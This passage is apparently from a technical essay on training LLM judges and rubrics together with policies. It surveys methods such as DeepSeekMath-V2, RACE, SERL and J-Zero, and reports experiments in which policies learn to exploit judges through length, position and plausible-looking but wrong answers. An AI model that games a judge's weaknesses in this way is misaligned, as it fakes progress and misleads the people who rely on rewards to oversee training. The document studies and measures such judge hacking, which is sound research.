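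A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't show which steps were sound. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds a judge that reads mathematical solutions in short slices and marks each as sound or unsound. The policy's reward is the verifier's result plus the share of slices the judge marks as sound.

The judge's own training uses two signals. It has to tell the policy's slices from slices of reference solutions, and its marks should agree with whether the final answer was correct. The agreement signal is rough. If one slip in a long solution leads to a wrong answer, it counts against the judge for accepting any of the sound slices. Still, the judge contributed something that the verifier could not:

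| Training of a 7-billion-parameter policy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Verifier only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Verifier and frozen judge | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Co-trained judge, agreement signal only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Co-trained judge, discriminator signal only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Co-trained judge, both signals | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Updating the judge rather than freezing it improved accuracy by 2.7 and 2.3 points, and the discriminator signal seems to have helped at least as much as the verifier signal. Each score averages 30 attempts per problem across three training runs, so chance is a less likely explanation than in most of these comparisons. *RL Tango* (2025) has a similar design, alternating between training a policy and training a judge that comments on each step of the policy's solutions.

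A proof may have no final answer to check. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof only if it is in a formal language, and most mathematicians write in prose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a judge for prose proofs. They call it a verifier, but it is a learned model, and the reason to trust it is that mathematicians labelled its first training data.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. The judge writes an analysis of a proof followed by a score, and receives a higher reward the closer its score is to the expert's.

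This leaves a loophole, because a judge that correctly gives a proof a 0 gets the full reward even if the faults it describes don't exist. To close it, the experts also rated the judge's analyses, and the researchers trained a second judge to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although this was measured by the second judge itself. The first judge's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

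The policy learns from this judge and also has to assess its own proof. Let $s$ be the judge's score for the proof, $s'$ the policy's own score, and $m$ the rating of the policy's analysis. The reward for a properly formatted answer is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

If the policy writes a hopeless proof and rates it as perfect, it gets no reward. If it rates the proof as a failure and explains the flaws well, it gets up to 0.24. A half-right proof gets at most 0.62 with an accurate self-assessment and 0.50 with an overconfident one. The reward therefore encourages the policy to look for its own mistakes and, even more, to fix them before it finishes.

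As the policy improves, its errors become subtler, and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling in a way that spends more computation on each proof than the judge does in training:

- The judge analyses the same proof many times.
- Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the second judge examines that report several times, and a majority has to confirm it.
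- If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, that score becomes the label.
- If no analysis reports a fault that holds up, the label is 1.
- The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

An unreliable judge can produce fairly reliable labels by analysing the same output many times. If it finds a certain flaw in only 20% of its analyses, and each analysis is independent, it has a 97% chance of finding the flaw at least once in 16 attempts. Training on the resulting labels teaches the judge to find in one analysis the flaws that previously took many. It also helps that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

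Repeated judging does not catch a flaw that the judge always misses. A proof with such a flaw gets a label of 1, and the next update further trains the judge to accept the argument. A policy that happened on this kind of argument would be rewarded for using it again. Automated labels replaced expert labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, so the only remaining protection was the experts' quality checks, which found that the labels agreed well with their own judgments.

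The competition results are good evidence that this did not become a serious problem. For each problem, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, had the judge analyse each proof 64 times, and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. This search selects very strongly for proofs that the judge scores highly. If the judge had often missed certain kinds of error, the search should have produced wrong proofs with perfect scores. Experts graded the final proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On the problems that it didn't fully solve, the policy typically identified the real faults in its own proofs.

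Shao and colleagues did not train a policy against a frozen copy of the first judge, so it isn't clear how much of this success came from updating the judge. The result does show that human labels can start a process that continues for a while without them. Mathematics is well suited to this because experts nearly always agree on whether a step follows, and a specific objection to a step is usually easy to confirm.

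### Rewriting the rubric as the policy improves

In open-ended tasks, a developer can leave the judge frozen and update the rubric it applies. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* and call their method RACE. One 8-billion-parameter model serves as both policy and rubric writer, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge scores the policy's answers against the rubric.

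RACE addresses the problem from the tides example, where every answer comes to satisfy the judge. Chen and colleagues first examined an earlier method, EvoLM, which switches between policy and rubric training every 50 steps. After 1,000 steps, 44% of its groups had identical rewards. Throughout RACE's training, about a quarter of groups had identical rewards. In more than 95% of those groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so the rubrics had mostly become too easy.

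RACE sorts the groups of answers as they arrive. If the rewards differ, the policy trains on the group. If the rewards are nearly equal because the answers are nearly the same, RACE skips the group. If the answers differ but the rubric scores them nearly the same, RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the rubric writer. That training starts when too many groups have high and nearly equal scores, and stops when the rubrics stop improving.

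| Version of RACE | Policy's average on eight benchmarks | Accuracy of the rubrics on RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Policy trains on every group | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| Rubric writer trains on randomly chosen data | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| Removes only groups with collapsed rewards | 70.9 | 45.1 |
| Phases of random length | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed phases | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Thresholds stay at their initial values | 72.1 | 47.1 |

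Every part of RACE seems to help, but the results are sensitive to its settings. Shorter target phases reduced the policy's average score to 71.4, and so did a lower target for the share of groups to filter out. EvoLM scored 71.3, so either change removes nearly all of RACE's advantage over it. Much of the drop came from a single reasoning benchmark.

Although RACE takes its prompts from a collection of preference data, it uses no human preferences. The frozen judge decides which of the two saved answers is better, using the old rubric. If the old rubric separated them by a margin $m_{\text{old}}$ and a new one separates them by $m_{\text{new}}$ in the same direction, the rubric writer's reward is

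$$\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

Suppose the old rubric gave two essays 0.90 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives them 0.85 and 0.80 gets a reward of 0.5, and one that gives them 0.90 and 0.75 gets the maximum of 1. A new rubric that gives them 0.80 and 0.90 gets the minimum of −1, even if the second essay is better. RACE can therefore make the judge's existing preferences more consistent, but it cannot detect when one of them is wrong.

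The same paper compares RACE with Rubric-ARM, a method that trains its rubrics on preference labels. Rubric-ARM scored 56.1 on RewardBench 2, well above RACE's 49.2, but the policy trained with it averaged only 70.8. One possible reason is that Rubric-ARM's rubric writer stays frozen during policy training. The mismatch was even larger for a frozen judge from the Skywork family, which scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2 but produced the worst policy in the comparison, at 63.5. As in the experiments at Meta, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted its effect in training.

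Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, give people's standards a more direct role. They train a policy and a rubric writer together on medical questions for which rubrics already exist. The rubric writer earns more when its criteria separate the policy's answers and differ from one another. It also earns more when they resemble the existing rubric and when they help the policy to revise its answers so that they score better on that rubric. In the last row of this table, the researchers removed the existing rubrics from the training:

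| Training of a 4-billion-parameter policy | HealthBench Hard (medical) | RaR-Medicine (medical) | MT-Bench, first turn (general chat) | FollowBench (following instructions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| Existing rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| Co-trained rubrics, with the existing ones as an anchor | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 53.9 |
| Co-trained rubrics, no anchor | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.6 | 34.5 |

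Without the anchor, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench, the benchmark closest to its training data, but did worse than the untrained model on the other three. HealthBench results alone would have made the anchor seem almost unimportant. The fixed rubrics did similar damage, so human standards alone weren't enough either. Each experiment ran only once, and the same model judged answers in training and in the medical tests, so the size of the HealthBench gains is uncertain.

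A rubric is only one part of the procedure that turns a judge's opinion into a reward. If the reward is an average across criteria, for example, adding a criterion for accuracy may only slightly lower the score of a story that contains invented statistics. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an automated designer revise the whole scoring procedure every five steps. The designer can add criteria, turn a criterion into a penalty or change how the scores combine. It looks for problems in the policy's recent answers, drafts several revisions and tests each one on the same set of saved answers. It keeps the current procedure if no revision is better.

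On a role-playing benchmark, the policy scored 60.9 before training, 59.9 after training with a fixed rubric and 65.7 after training with EvoRS. Li and colleagues then used EvoRS's final scoring procedure, unchanged, to train a new policy from the start. That policy scored only 60.6. On writing, the differences were in the same direction but much smaller.

This is some of the best evidence that a judge's standard should change during training, since the final procedure already included every correction the designer had found. A standard suited to a skilled policy might give a beginner too little to learn from, or the new policy might have found different weaknesses that nobody was there to repair. The result doesn't show which explanation is right. The judge model also stayed fixed, so EvoRS can correct how the reward uses the judge's judgments, but it can't add to the judge's knowledge.

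### From checkable tasks to essays

The technical report for Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes updating the critic with results from checkable tasks and also using it to score tasks that have no check. The hope is that learning from its mistakes on mathematics and code will also make the critic a better judge of essays.

Some of the skill a judge learns on checkable tasks probably carries over to essays. Essays can contain calculation errors and conclusions that don't follow from their premises, and a judge that has learned to look for these in mathematics might look for them in essays too. Checkable tasks can also teach a judge to give less weight to a confident tone, because many confident solutions are wrong.

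A verifier corrects only the judge's mistakes that affect the verifier's own result. A judge could learn to ignore confidence when grading mathematics but still reward it in essays, and no test case would reveal the problem. The policy also keeps adapting to the essay judge and will tend to find weaknesses specific to essays, such as rewarding invented anecdotes, which never come up when it writes code.

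The experiments described here offer only indirect evidence. *DeepSeekMath-V2* shows a judge's skill extending from easier proofs to harder ones, which is encouraging, but the kind of task stayed the same. Liu and colleagues removed the final answer. Their policy wrote only the first three slices of each solution, and all its reward came from the judge. It reached 57.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.3% for ordinary training with a verifier, in less than half the time. The judge was therefore useful on text that no verifier had checked, but it was still judging mathematics, where it had learned to recognize good reasoning.

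*EvoRubrics* provides a test across subjects, although its anchor was a set of rubrics and not a verifier. After training on medical questions, the rubric writers helped a judge choose the better of two answers on a general benchmark, where choosing at random would get 50%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 48.9% to 51.9% with the smaller model and from 50.0% to 52.4% with the larger one. On science and engineering questions, however, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 49.2%.

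The experiments at Meta support both sides. Models generally learn to reason well by training on checkable problems, and the reasoning judges in those experiments were harder to exploit than ordinary ones. But the policies still misled the gold judge, so skill at reasoning is not enough to make an essay judge safe from exploitation.

A more direct test would train two copies of a judge alongside the same policy, and update only one with a verifier's results on mathematics and code. Human experts would then compare essays from late in training, and the researchers would measure how often each copy agreed with the experts. Including essays with different kinds of planted flaws would help. I would expect the updated copy to be better at spotting an arithmetic slip or a contradiction, but I see much less reason to expect it to be better at spotting a dull argument or a misleading choice of examples.

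A developer would still need human labels on the essays to find out whether the transfer was working. The developer can also use those labels to correct the judge directly, as Anthropic did with its weekly comparisons, and use the verifier's results for the errors that a program can catch.

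## Judges whose training labels are made inside the loop

Several methods try to avoid verifiers and human labels by having the models generate the judge's training labels. If this worked reliably, a developer could keep improving a model's essays for as long as computing power was available. But the labels may only reflect the models' existing judgments.

### Two answers and no outside label

Suppose the tides prompt has only two possible answers, "the moon" and "the wind", and nothing outside the loop indicates which is right. The developer has to decide what to reward the judge for.

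Rewarding the judge for rejecting answers fails at once, because it would reject everything. The developer could instead force the judge to approve exactly one of the two answers. The judge then learns to approve whichever answer the policy isn't giving, the policy learns to give whichever answer the judge approves, and the two cycle, as in the Dirac-GAN. At the equilibrium both choose at random, so the policy blames the wind half the time.

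The other natural choice is to reward agreement. Both models earn 1 when the policy gives the answer that the judge approves, and 0 otherwise. If the policy answers "the moon" with probability $a$ and the judge approves "the moon" with probability $b$, each model's average reward is

$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)=\tfrac12+2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right).$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when both models always choose the moon or both always choose the wind. Either outcome is an equilibrium, because a model that changed its choice alone would earn nothing.

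Swapping the two labels everywhere, in both the policy's answers and the judge's standard, changes the probabilities to $1-a$ and $1-b$, but the formula gives the same number. The rewards therefore can't favour the right answer. This remains true with more possible answers, more complicated rewards, a larger judge or a longer run, as long as the developer calculates the rewards only from the models' answers and verdicts and builds in no preference between answers.

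Only the starting point can determine which of the two equilibria the models reach. If both models follow the slope of the reward at the same rate, they end at the moon when $a+b$ starts above 1 and at the wind when it starts below 1. For example, if the policy starts out saying "the moon" 70% of the time and the judge approves that answer 40% of the time, both end at the moon. If the judge approves it only 20% of the time, both end at the wind, even though the policy was mostly right at the start.

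A collection of references breaks the symmetry, because swapping the real and generated examples changes the discriminator's reward. This works even if one model is both generator and discriminator. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, use such a model but keep a real dataset in the loop. They warn that self-judging without such data can drift or lead to reward hacking.

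The swapping argument is weaker in practice than in theory, because the two answers aren't interchangeable to a trained language model. It has read a great deal about the moon and the tides, so it starts out strongly favoring the correct answer and may never come near the wrong equilibrium. But in that case the correct result comes from the starting weights rather than the joint training. If the policy and the judge start with the same misconception, the same training will strengthen it.

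Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that when one model sets tasks, solves them and checks the solutions, the loop adds no new information in Shannon's sense, because all three activities draw on the same pretrained weights. The loop can still make existing information easier to learn. For example, a model can multiply two primes and set the product as a factoring problem. Multiplying is much easier than factoring, so the model can pose and check problems that it can't yet solve.

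An equivalent for essays is hard to find. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach currently works only where answers are easy to check, and that rewarding a judge for self-consistency doesn't guarantee a better judge. Even in their small self-play experiment on code, the amount of learnable structure in the generated tasks fluctuated widely instead of growing, and the solver's ability declined.

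### Models that score their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one 70-billion-parameter model write four answers to each prompt and score them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for training the next version, which then scored its own answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model won 9.94% of comparisons before this training, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Its scores also became closer to human rankings, although the new training data contained no examples of judging.

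The process relied on people and another model. Yuan and colleagues trained the starting model on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 scoring examples, keeping the scoring examples only if their scores matched human rankings. The scoring instructions listed five criteria. During each round, Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts to help the researchers decide when to stop. Performance did not improve on some tasks, such as mathematics and logical reasoning, and the researchers concluded that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge.

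*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version of self-rewarding in which an answer's reward is the log-probability that the model gives it. Training on this reward makes likely answers more likely. Suppose a model chooses between "the moon" and "the wind", and each round squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A model that starts out saying "the moon" 60% of the time will say it 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. A model that starts at 40% moves towards "the wind" just as quickly. This training can improve a model that is usually right but inconsistent, which may explain a good part of the early gains from self-rewarding, but it can't correct an answer that the model usually gets wrong.

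Yuan and colleagues had trained the judge only indirectly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains it directly by having the same model, which already writes and judges answers, also act as a meta-judge. The model judges an answer up to 11 times, then compares those evaluations in pairs as meta-judge. The best and worst evaluations become a preference pair for training the judge. Over four rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding without the meta-judge. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two rounds, so this is limited evidence about how long a judge can keep improving this way.

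Nothing outside the model checks the meta-judge, so the original problem recurs one level up. The judge tended to favour long answers, and the meta-judge similarly tended to favour long evaluations. The researchers had to correct both biases by hand, choosing the shortest of the high-scoring answers and discarding pairs in which the preferred evaluation was too long.

### Rewarding consistency

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses almost exactly the agreement reward from the two-answer example. An 8-billion-parameter model writes four answers to a prompt and then compares every pair four times. An answer's reward is its share of wins. A verdict's reward is 1 if it agrees with the overall ranking that the verdicts produce, and −1 if it disagrees. Training uses no KL penalty.

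After a few dozen training steps, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the judge's reward it reached only 54.5%, so rewarding consistency helped. This may be because the overall ranking averages out some of the noise in individual verdicts. The judge's average reward settled at about 0.6, so roughly 80% of its verdicts agreed with its own ranking. That figure measures only consistency, and it would be the same if the verdicts and the ranking were both reversed.

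SERL also provides a real example of a judge adopting an arbitrary standard. The model compares each pair of answers in both orders. When Ou and colleagues removed this precaution, the judge came to prefer whichever answer appeared second. Suppose the four answers always appear in the same order. A judge that always picks the second of a pair ranks the fourth answer first and the first answer last. Every verdict agrees with that ranking, so the judge earns the full reward regardless of what the answers contain. When the order is reversed half the time, all four answers tie and this judge earns nothing.

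Reversing the order of the answers removes that equilibrium because the developer knows that position has nothing to do with quality. It does not remove a shared preference for length or flowery prose, which the judge can recognize in either position. SERL needed a separate rule for length, which counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives shorter winners more reward. Without this rule, summaries grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few training iterations. Each such rule adds information about quality that the models' agreement could not provide.

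The judge's instructions contributed still more. They listed factuality, conciseness, objectivity and helpfulness for summaries, and five criteria from a published writing rubric for stories. GPT-4o evaluated the finished summaries and stories by the same criteria, so the results show improvement by that standard but can't show whether the loop would have found a good standard on its own.

### Rewarding useful criticism

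Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, start from a better idea of what makes a good judge. If a criticism is sound, the writer should be able to use it to improve the work. Their method, CoNL, runs four copies of one model with different instructions, such as to be rigorous or sceptical. Each copy writes a solution, ranks and criticizes the group's solutions, revises its own, and then ranks the revisions. A Bradley–Terry model turns each set of rankings into scores, and the reward for copy $i$'s criticism is

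$$\sum_{k}\max\left(0,\ V_k^{\text{final}}-V_k^{\text{initial}}\right),$$

where the sum covers the copies it criticized and $V_k$ is the score of copy $k$'s solution. Two further rewards go to solutions with high final scores and to final rankings that agree with the majority. The initial rankings earn nothing, because otherwise a copy could rate a rival's first attempt unfairly low and then take credit for its recovery.

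Two trained versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model make the fairest comparison, since both use the four-copy conversation:

| Training | DeepMath | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for matching the majority's answer | 78.8% | 69.8% |
| CoNL | 87.1% | 76.5% |

Without the reward for criticism, CoNL's accuracy on DeepMath fell to 83.5%. After training, criticism led the copies to correct 82.4% of wrong solutions on that benchmark and damaged only 3.1% of right ones. The copies trained on questions from the same benchmarks used to test them, though without the answers, so the results show that they got better at solving those questions but not how much of the improvement would carry over to new ones.

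CoNL still uses the copies' rankings to decide whether a revision is better, so the swapping argument applies in full. If all four copies believed that the wind causes the tides, one could criticize an answer for leaving out the wind, the revision would rise in the rankings, and the criticism would earn a reward. Sui and Hooi rely on the starting model to prevent this, explaining that its consensus must already correlate with quality. The scores are also relative, so if every solution improves by the same amount, no criticism earns a reward.

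That starting correlation is easier to get in mathematics, where there are many possible wrong answers, so copies that agree are often right. But four copies that agree about an essay may just share a preference. The later conference version of *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* extends the tests to creative writing, health advice and research planning, and reports that CoNL clearly beats other label-free methods. These tests are more relevant to essays, but good results on them still depend on what the model had learned before this training began.

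### J-Zero's three models

The most ambitious attempt is *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which describes its method as self-evolution from "zero data". It trains three models in turn: a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. The solver is the policy. In the main experiments, the solver and the challenger start from the same Qwen3 model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

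Each iteration has three stages:

- The challenger trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the solver scores badly, with penalties for repetitive or badly formatted tasks.
- The solver trains for 15 steps to get higher scores, on the tasks where its scores varied most from one answer to another.
- The judge trains for 8 steps on new preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

The opponent here is the challenger, since it is rewarded when the solver scores badly. The judge is not rewarded for giving high or low scores, which avoids the problem of a judge that rejects everything.

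Chu and colleagues label each pair of answers by how the answers were made, so that the labels don't depend on the judge's own scores. In the first kind of pair, the solver and the challenger both answer the same task. They label the solver's answer as better because the solver was rewarded for good answers during training, while the challenger only learned to write hard tasks.

In the second kind of pair, the challenger splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's ordinary answer. For a week's family holiday in Paris, the subtasks include finding flights, choosing hotels and planning activities for the children. Handling these separately may give a better plan than the model could write in one go. These pairs are particularly valuable because they can show the judge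 better work than the solver normally produces, which is necessary for raising the standard.

J-Zero improved through all ten iterations, while two earlier methods without outside data peaked after the second. With the 4-billion-parameter models, Chu and colleagues also tested versions with a frozen judge or only one kind of pair. The verifiable benchmarks cover mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following, and the unverifiable ones cover chat and creative writing, where other language models grade the responses.

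| Version | Verifiable benchmarks | Unverifiable benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Solver–challenger pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Decomposition pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Both kinds of pair | 54.38 | 20.81 |

With the frozen judge, the policy improved about as fast as with the updated judge for about three iterations, then stopped improving. It finished 1.66 points lower on the verifiable benchmarks and 4.44 points lower on the unverifiable ones, which supports the claim that updating the judge sustained the improvement. But most of the gain didn't depend on updating the judge, since training with the frozen judge produced 7.81 of the 9.47 points gained on verifiable tasks and 6.79 of the 11.23 gained on unverifiable ones.

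The gains also vary with the choice of judge and policy. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, updating added 0.56 and 2.75 points. When frozen, that judge beat the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge by 3.21 points on unverifiable tasks, so the choice of starting judge mattered almost as much as updating it. With a Llama policy that had already learned to follow instructions, the whole method added only 1.89 points on verifiable tasks and 0.35 on unverifiable ones. Much of the gain with Qwen may therefore have come from teaching an untuned model to behave like an assistant.

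### How far the labels are independent

In J-Zero, the judge's scores can affect its training labels, but only indirectly. Suppose the judge overrates a confident tone. The solver learns to sound confident, while the challenger, which gets no reward for answering, does not. When both answer the same task, the labeling rule marks the confident answer as better, and the judge's next update reinforces its mistake.

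Rubric training has a similar weakness when it labels answers by age. *EvoLM* (2026), the method that RACE tried to improve on, trains a rubric writer on the policy's own outputs. Another version of the work, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, explains that the training pairs compare current answers with earlier ones. If the current answer counts as the better one, the label is right only while the policy is improving. If the policy began to exploit the judge, the answers that exploit it would be labeled as better.

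This objection applies less to the decomposition pairs. The solver's writing goes into both answers, so a confident tone should largely cancel out, leaving the effect of dividing up the work. Reversing the judge's standard would not reverse these labels, so they break the symmetry of the two-answer example, provided the combined answers really are better.

Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the training, and asked which answer was better. Ignoring ties, it agreed with the decomposition labels only 21.1% of the time in the first iteration and less than half the time in the first three. Dividing up a task doesn't help a solver that can't yet handle the parts, and the challenger may also have been bad at combining them. Agreement passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached about 70 to 80%. For the solver–challenger pairs, agreement fell from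 87.9% to about 66% as the tasks became harder.

The paper argues that the two kinds of pair complement each other, so the judge always has a usable signal. That seems overstated for the first iteration. The judge trained on equal numbers of each kind, so by Claude's standard only about 55% of its labels were right, barely better than chance. J-Zero still did about as well as the frozen version in those early iterations, so a few steps of training on poor labels may not do much damage to a judge that starts out good.

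### What J-Zero gets from outside

J-Zero's judge started out good because it was Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data curated by people and AI models together. "Zero data" means only that J-Zero adds no outside examples once its own training starts. The human preferences the judge had already learned kept the loop working while half of its new labels were mostly wrong.

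Benchmark scores provided a second anchor. For every method, Chu and colleagues stopped training when the average score on either the verifiable or the unverifiable benchmarks began to fall, and kept the last checkpoint before the decline. J-Zero's scores were still rising after ten iterations, so this rule probably inflated its results less than it might have. But Chu and colleagues needed the benchmarks to tell that it was safe to continue. A developer working on a task without a benchmark would have only the judge's scores to decide when to stop.

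People also influenced which tasks the solver practised. The challenger's instructions list kinds of request, such as emails, explanations and travel plans, call for mathematics or logic only about one time in six, and include two complete examples. This is a much smaller contribution than a trained judge, but it keeps the challenger from drifting towards whatever tasks produce low scores.

The best evidence for J-Zero is its judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose labels are independent of the loop. Chu and colleagues tested every version of the judge, and average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. On the hard pairs, where the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, it rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. If the loop had only been strengthening the judge's bias toward polished answers, accuracy on these pairs should have fallen. The labels therefore seem to have taught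 the judge something true that it hadn't learned from its original training. None of the agreement-based methods has shown this as clearly.

This makes J-Zero a promising way to improve a judge that is already good, but it doesn't show that a loop can create one. One could test this directly by reversing the starting judge's scores, so that it prefers the worse answer in most pairs, and running the same training. J-Zero probably wouldn't recover, because the solver would learn to write badly, the solver–challenger pairs would label its bad answers as better, and the decomposition labels would be unreliable. A less drastic test would start the judge from a model with no preference training. If J-Zero still improved for ten iterations, the claim that it needs no outside data would be much stronger.

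## How far judge and truth drift apart without an outside check

Chu and colleagues could tell that J-Zero's judge was improving because RM-Bench has labels that the training loop did not produce. Without such labels, a rising reward could mean that the answers are improving or that the judge is accepting more bad ones. Researchers have measured the difference most clearly in school mathematics, where they can withhold the answer key from the judge and use it to check the judge's scores.

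### A hidden answer key

In an experiment from July 2026, researchers trained the language model Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It then judged each answer when given the problem but not the correct result, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. The researchers paired passing answers with failing answers to the same problem and used direct preference optimization to make the passing answers more likely.

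They then audited the model on 1,319 other problems. A program compared each final answer with the answer key, which never appeared in a prompt or affected a reward. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. By the end, the judge accepted more than nine in ten wrong answers.

A control run used the same training but rewarded exact matches to the answer key. The inflated scores did not appear, so the judge's reward, not the training algorithm, had created the false impression of progress. But even with a perfect reward, accuracy hardly improved in so short a run, so the judge's reward does not explain the lack of real progress.

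The same model served as policy and judge, as in co-training, but no part of its training taught it to judge. The preference pairs contained answers but no verdicts, so nothing corrected the judge when it accepted a wrong answer. Changes in the judge can't fully explain the rise, because judges from other model families, whose weights stayed fixed, also accepted many of the new wrong answers. The experiment measures how large the gap between an uncorrected judge's verdicts and the truth can grow as the policy trains, but it doesn't test whether correcting the judge would have closed that gap.

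### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is $(1-m)a+f(1-a)$, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

$$f(1-a)-ma\ \le\ 1-a.$$

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is largest when the judge accepts everything. With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap can't exceed 0.80, and in the experiment it reached 0.74.

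The low accuracy was partly artificial, because the researchers had switched off the model's reasoning and made it reply in a short fixed format. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason, and at that accuracy the gap can't exceed 0.07. The gap was indeed far smaller when the policy reasoned normally than when its reasoning was off. The headline figures therefore have little relevance to a capable model on easy problems, but they are more relevant to problems near the limit of a model's ability.

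A test on programming problems supports this. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning switched on, write 16 solutions to each of 120 recent problems. Acting as its own judge, the model then rated the solutions, and the researchers compared its top-rated solution with a random one. Choosing by rating increased the gap between the judge's pass rate and the pass rate on hidden unit tests from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. No training took place, so the judge's weights didn't change.

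Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern on GSM8K with GRPO, frozen judges and policies that wrote out their working. These are some of the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which started with an accuracy of 33%:

| Frozen judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
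| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within a model family, larger judges held up better, but family also made a large difference among the three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training against the correct answers raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, a gain that none of the judges produced. Even correct rewards brought no detectable improvement for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

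The accepted errors were often ordinary. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this answer a score of 0.82.

Even a fixed judge can stay close to the truth during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge's scores beforehand to match the actual probability of being right. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. With a less well calibrated judge, the reward fell further below accuracy. The run was short, but Wang's weaker judges were accepting most wrong answers well before step 100.

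### Why other judges share the errors

In the hidden-key experiment, requiring judges from different companies to agree still let many wrong answers through. An answer passed only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it, yet 55% of the wrong answers passed in one run. For 255 questions, all three judges accepted the answer given after the first round of training but had not all accepted the earlier one. For 117 of those questions, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

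The researchers argue that a judge shown an answer mostly scores how plausible it looks. Some judges are stricter than others, but the same features, such as tidy steps and a definite result, make an answer look plausible to all of them. As training makes the answers more plausible, every judge becomes more likely to accept them. Neither majority voting nor requiring unanimity can fix this, because any rule of this kind accepts more answers when each judge does.

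If the three judges had made their errors independently, about 47% of the wrong answers would have passed instead of 55%. Correlation between the judges therefore made the panel somewhat worse, but most of the problem was that training against one judge had produced answers that fooled each of the others separately. Training against the whole panel didn't help. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

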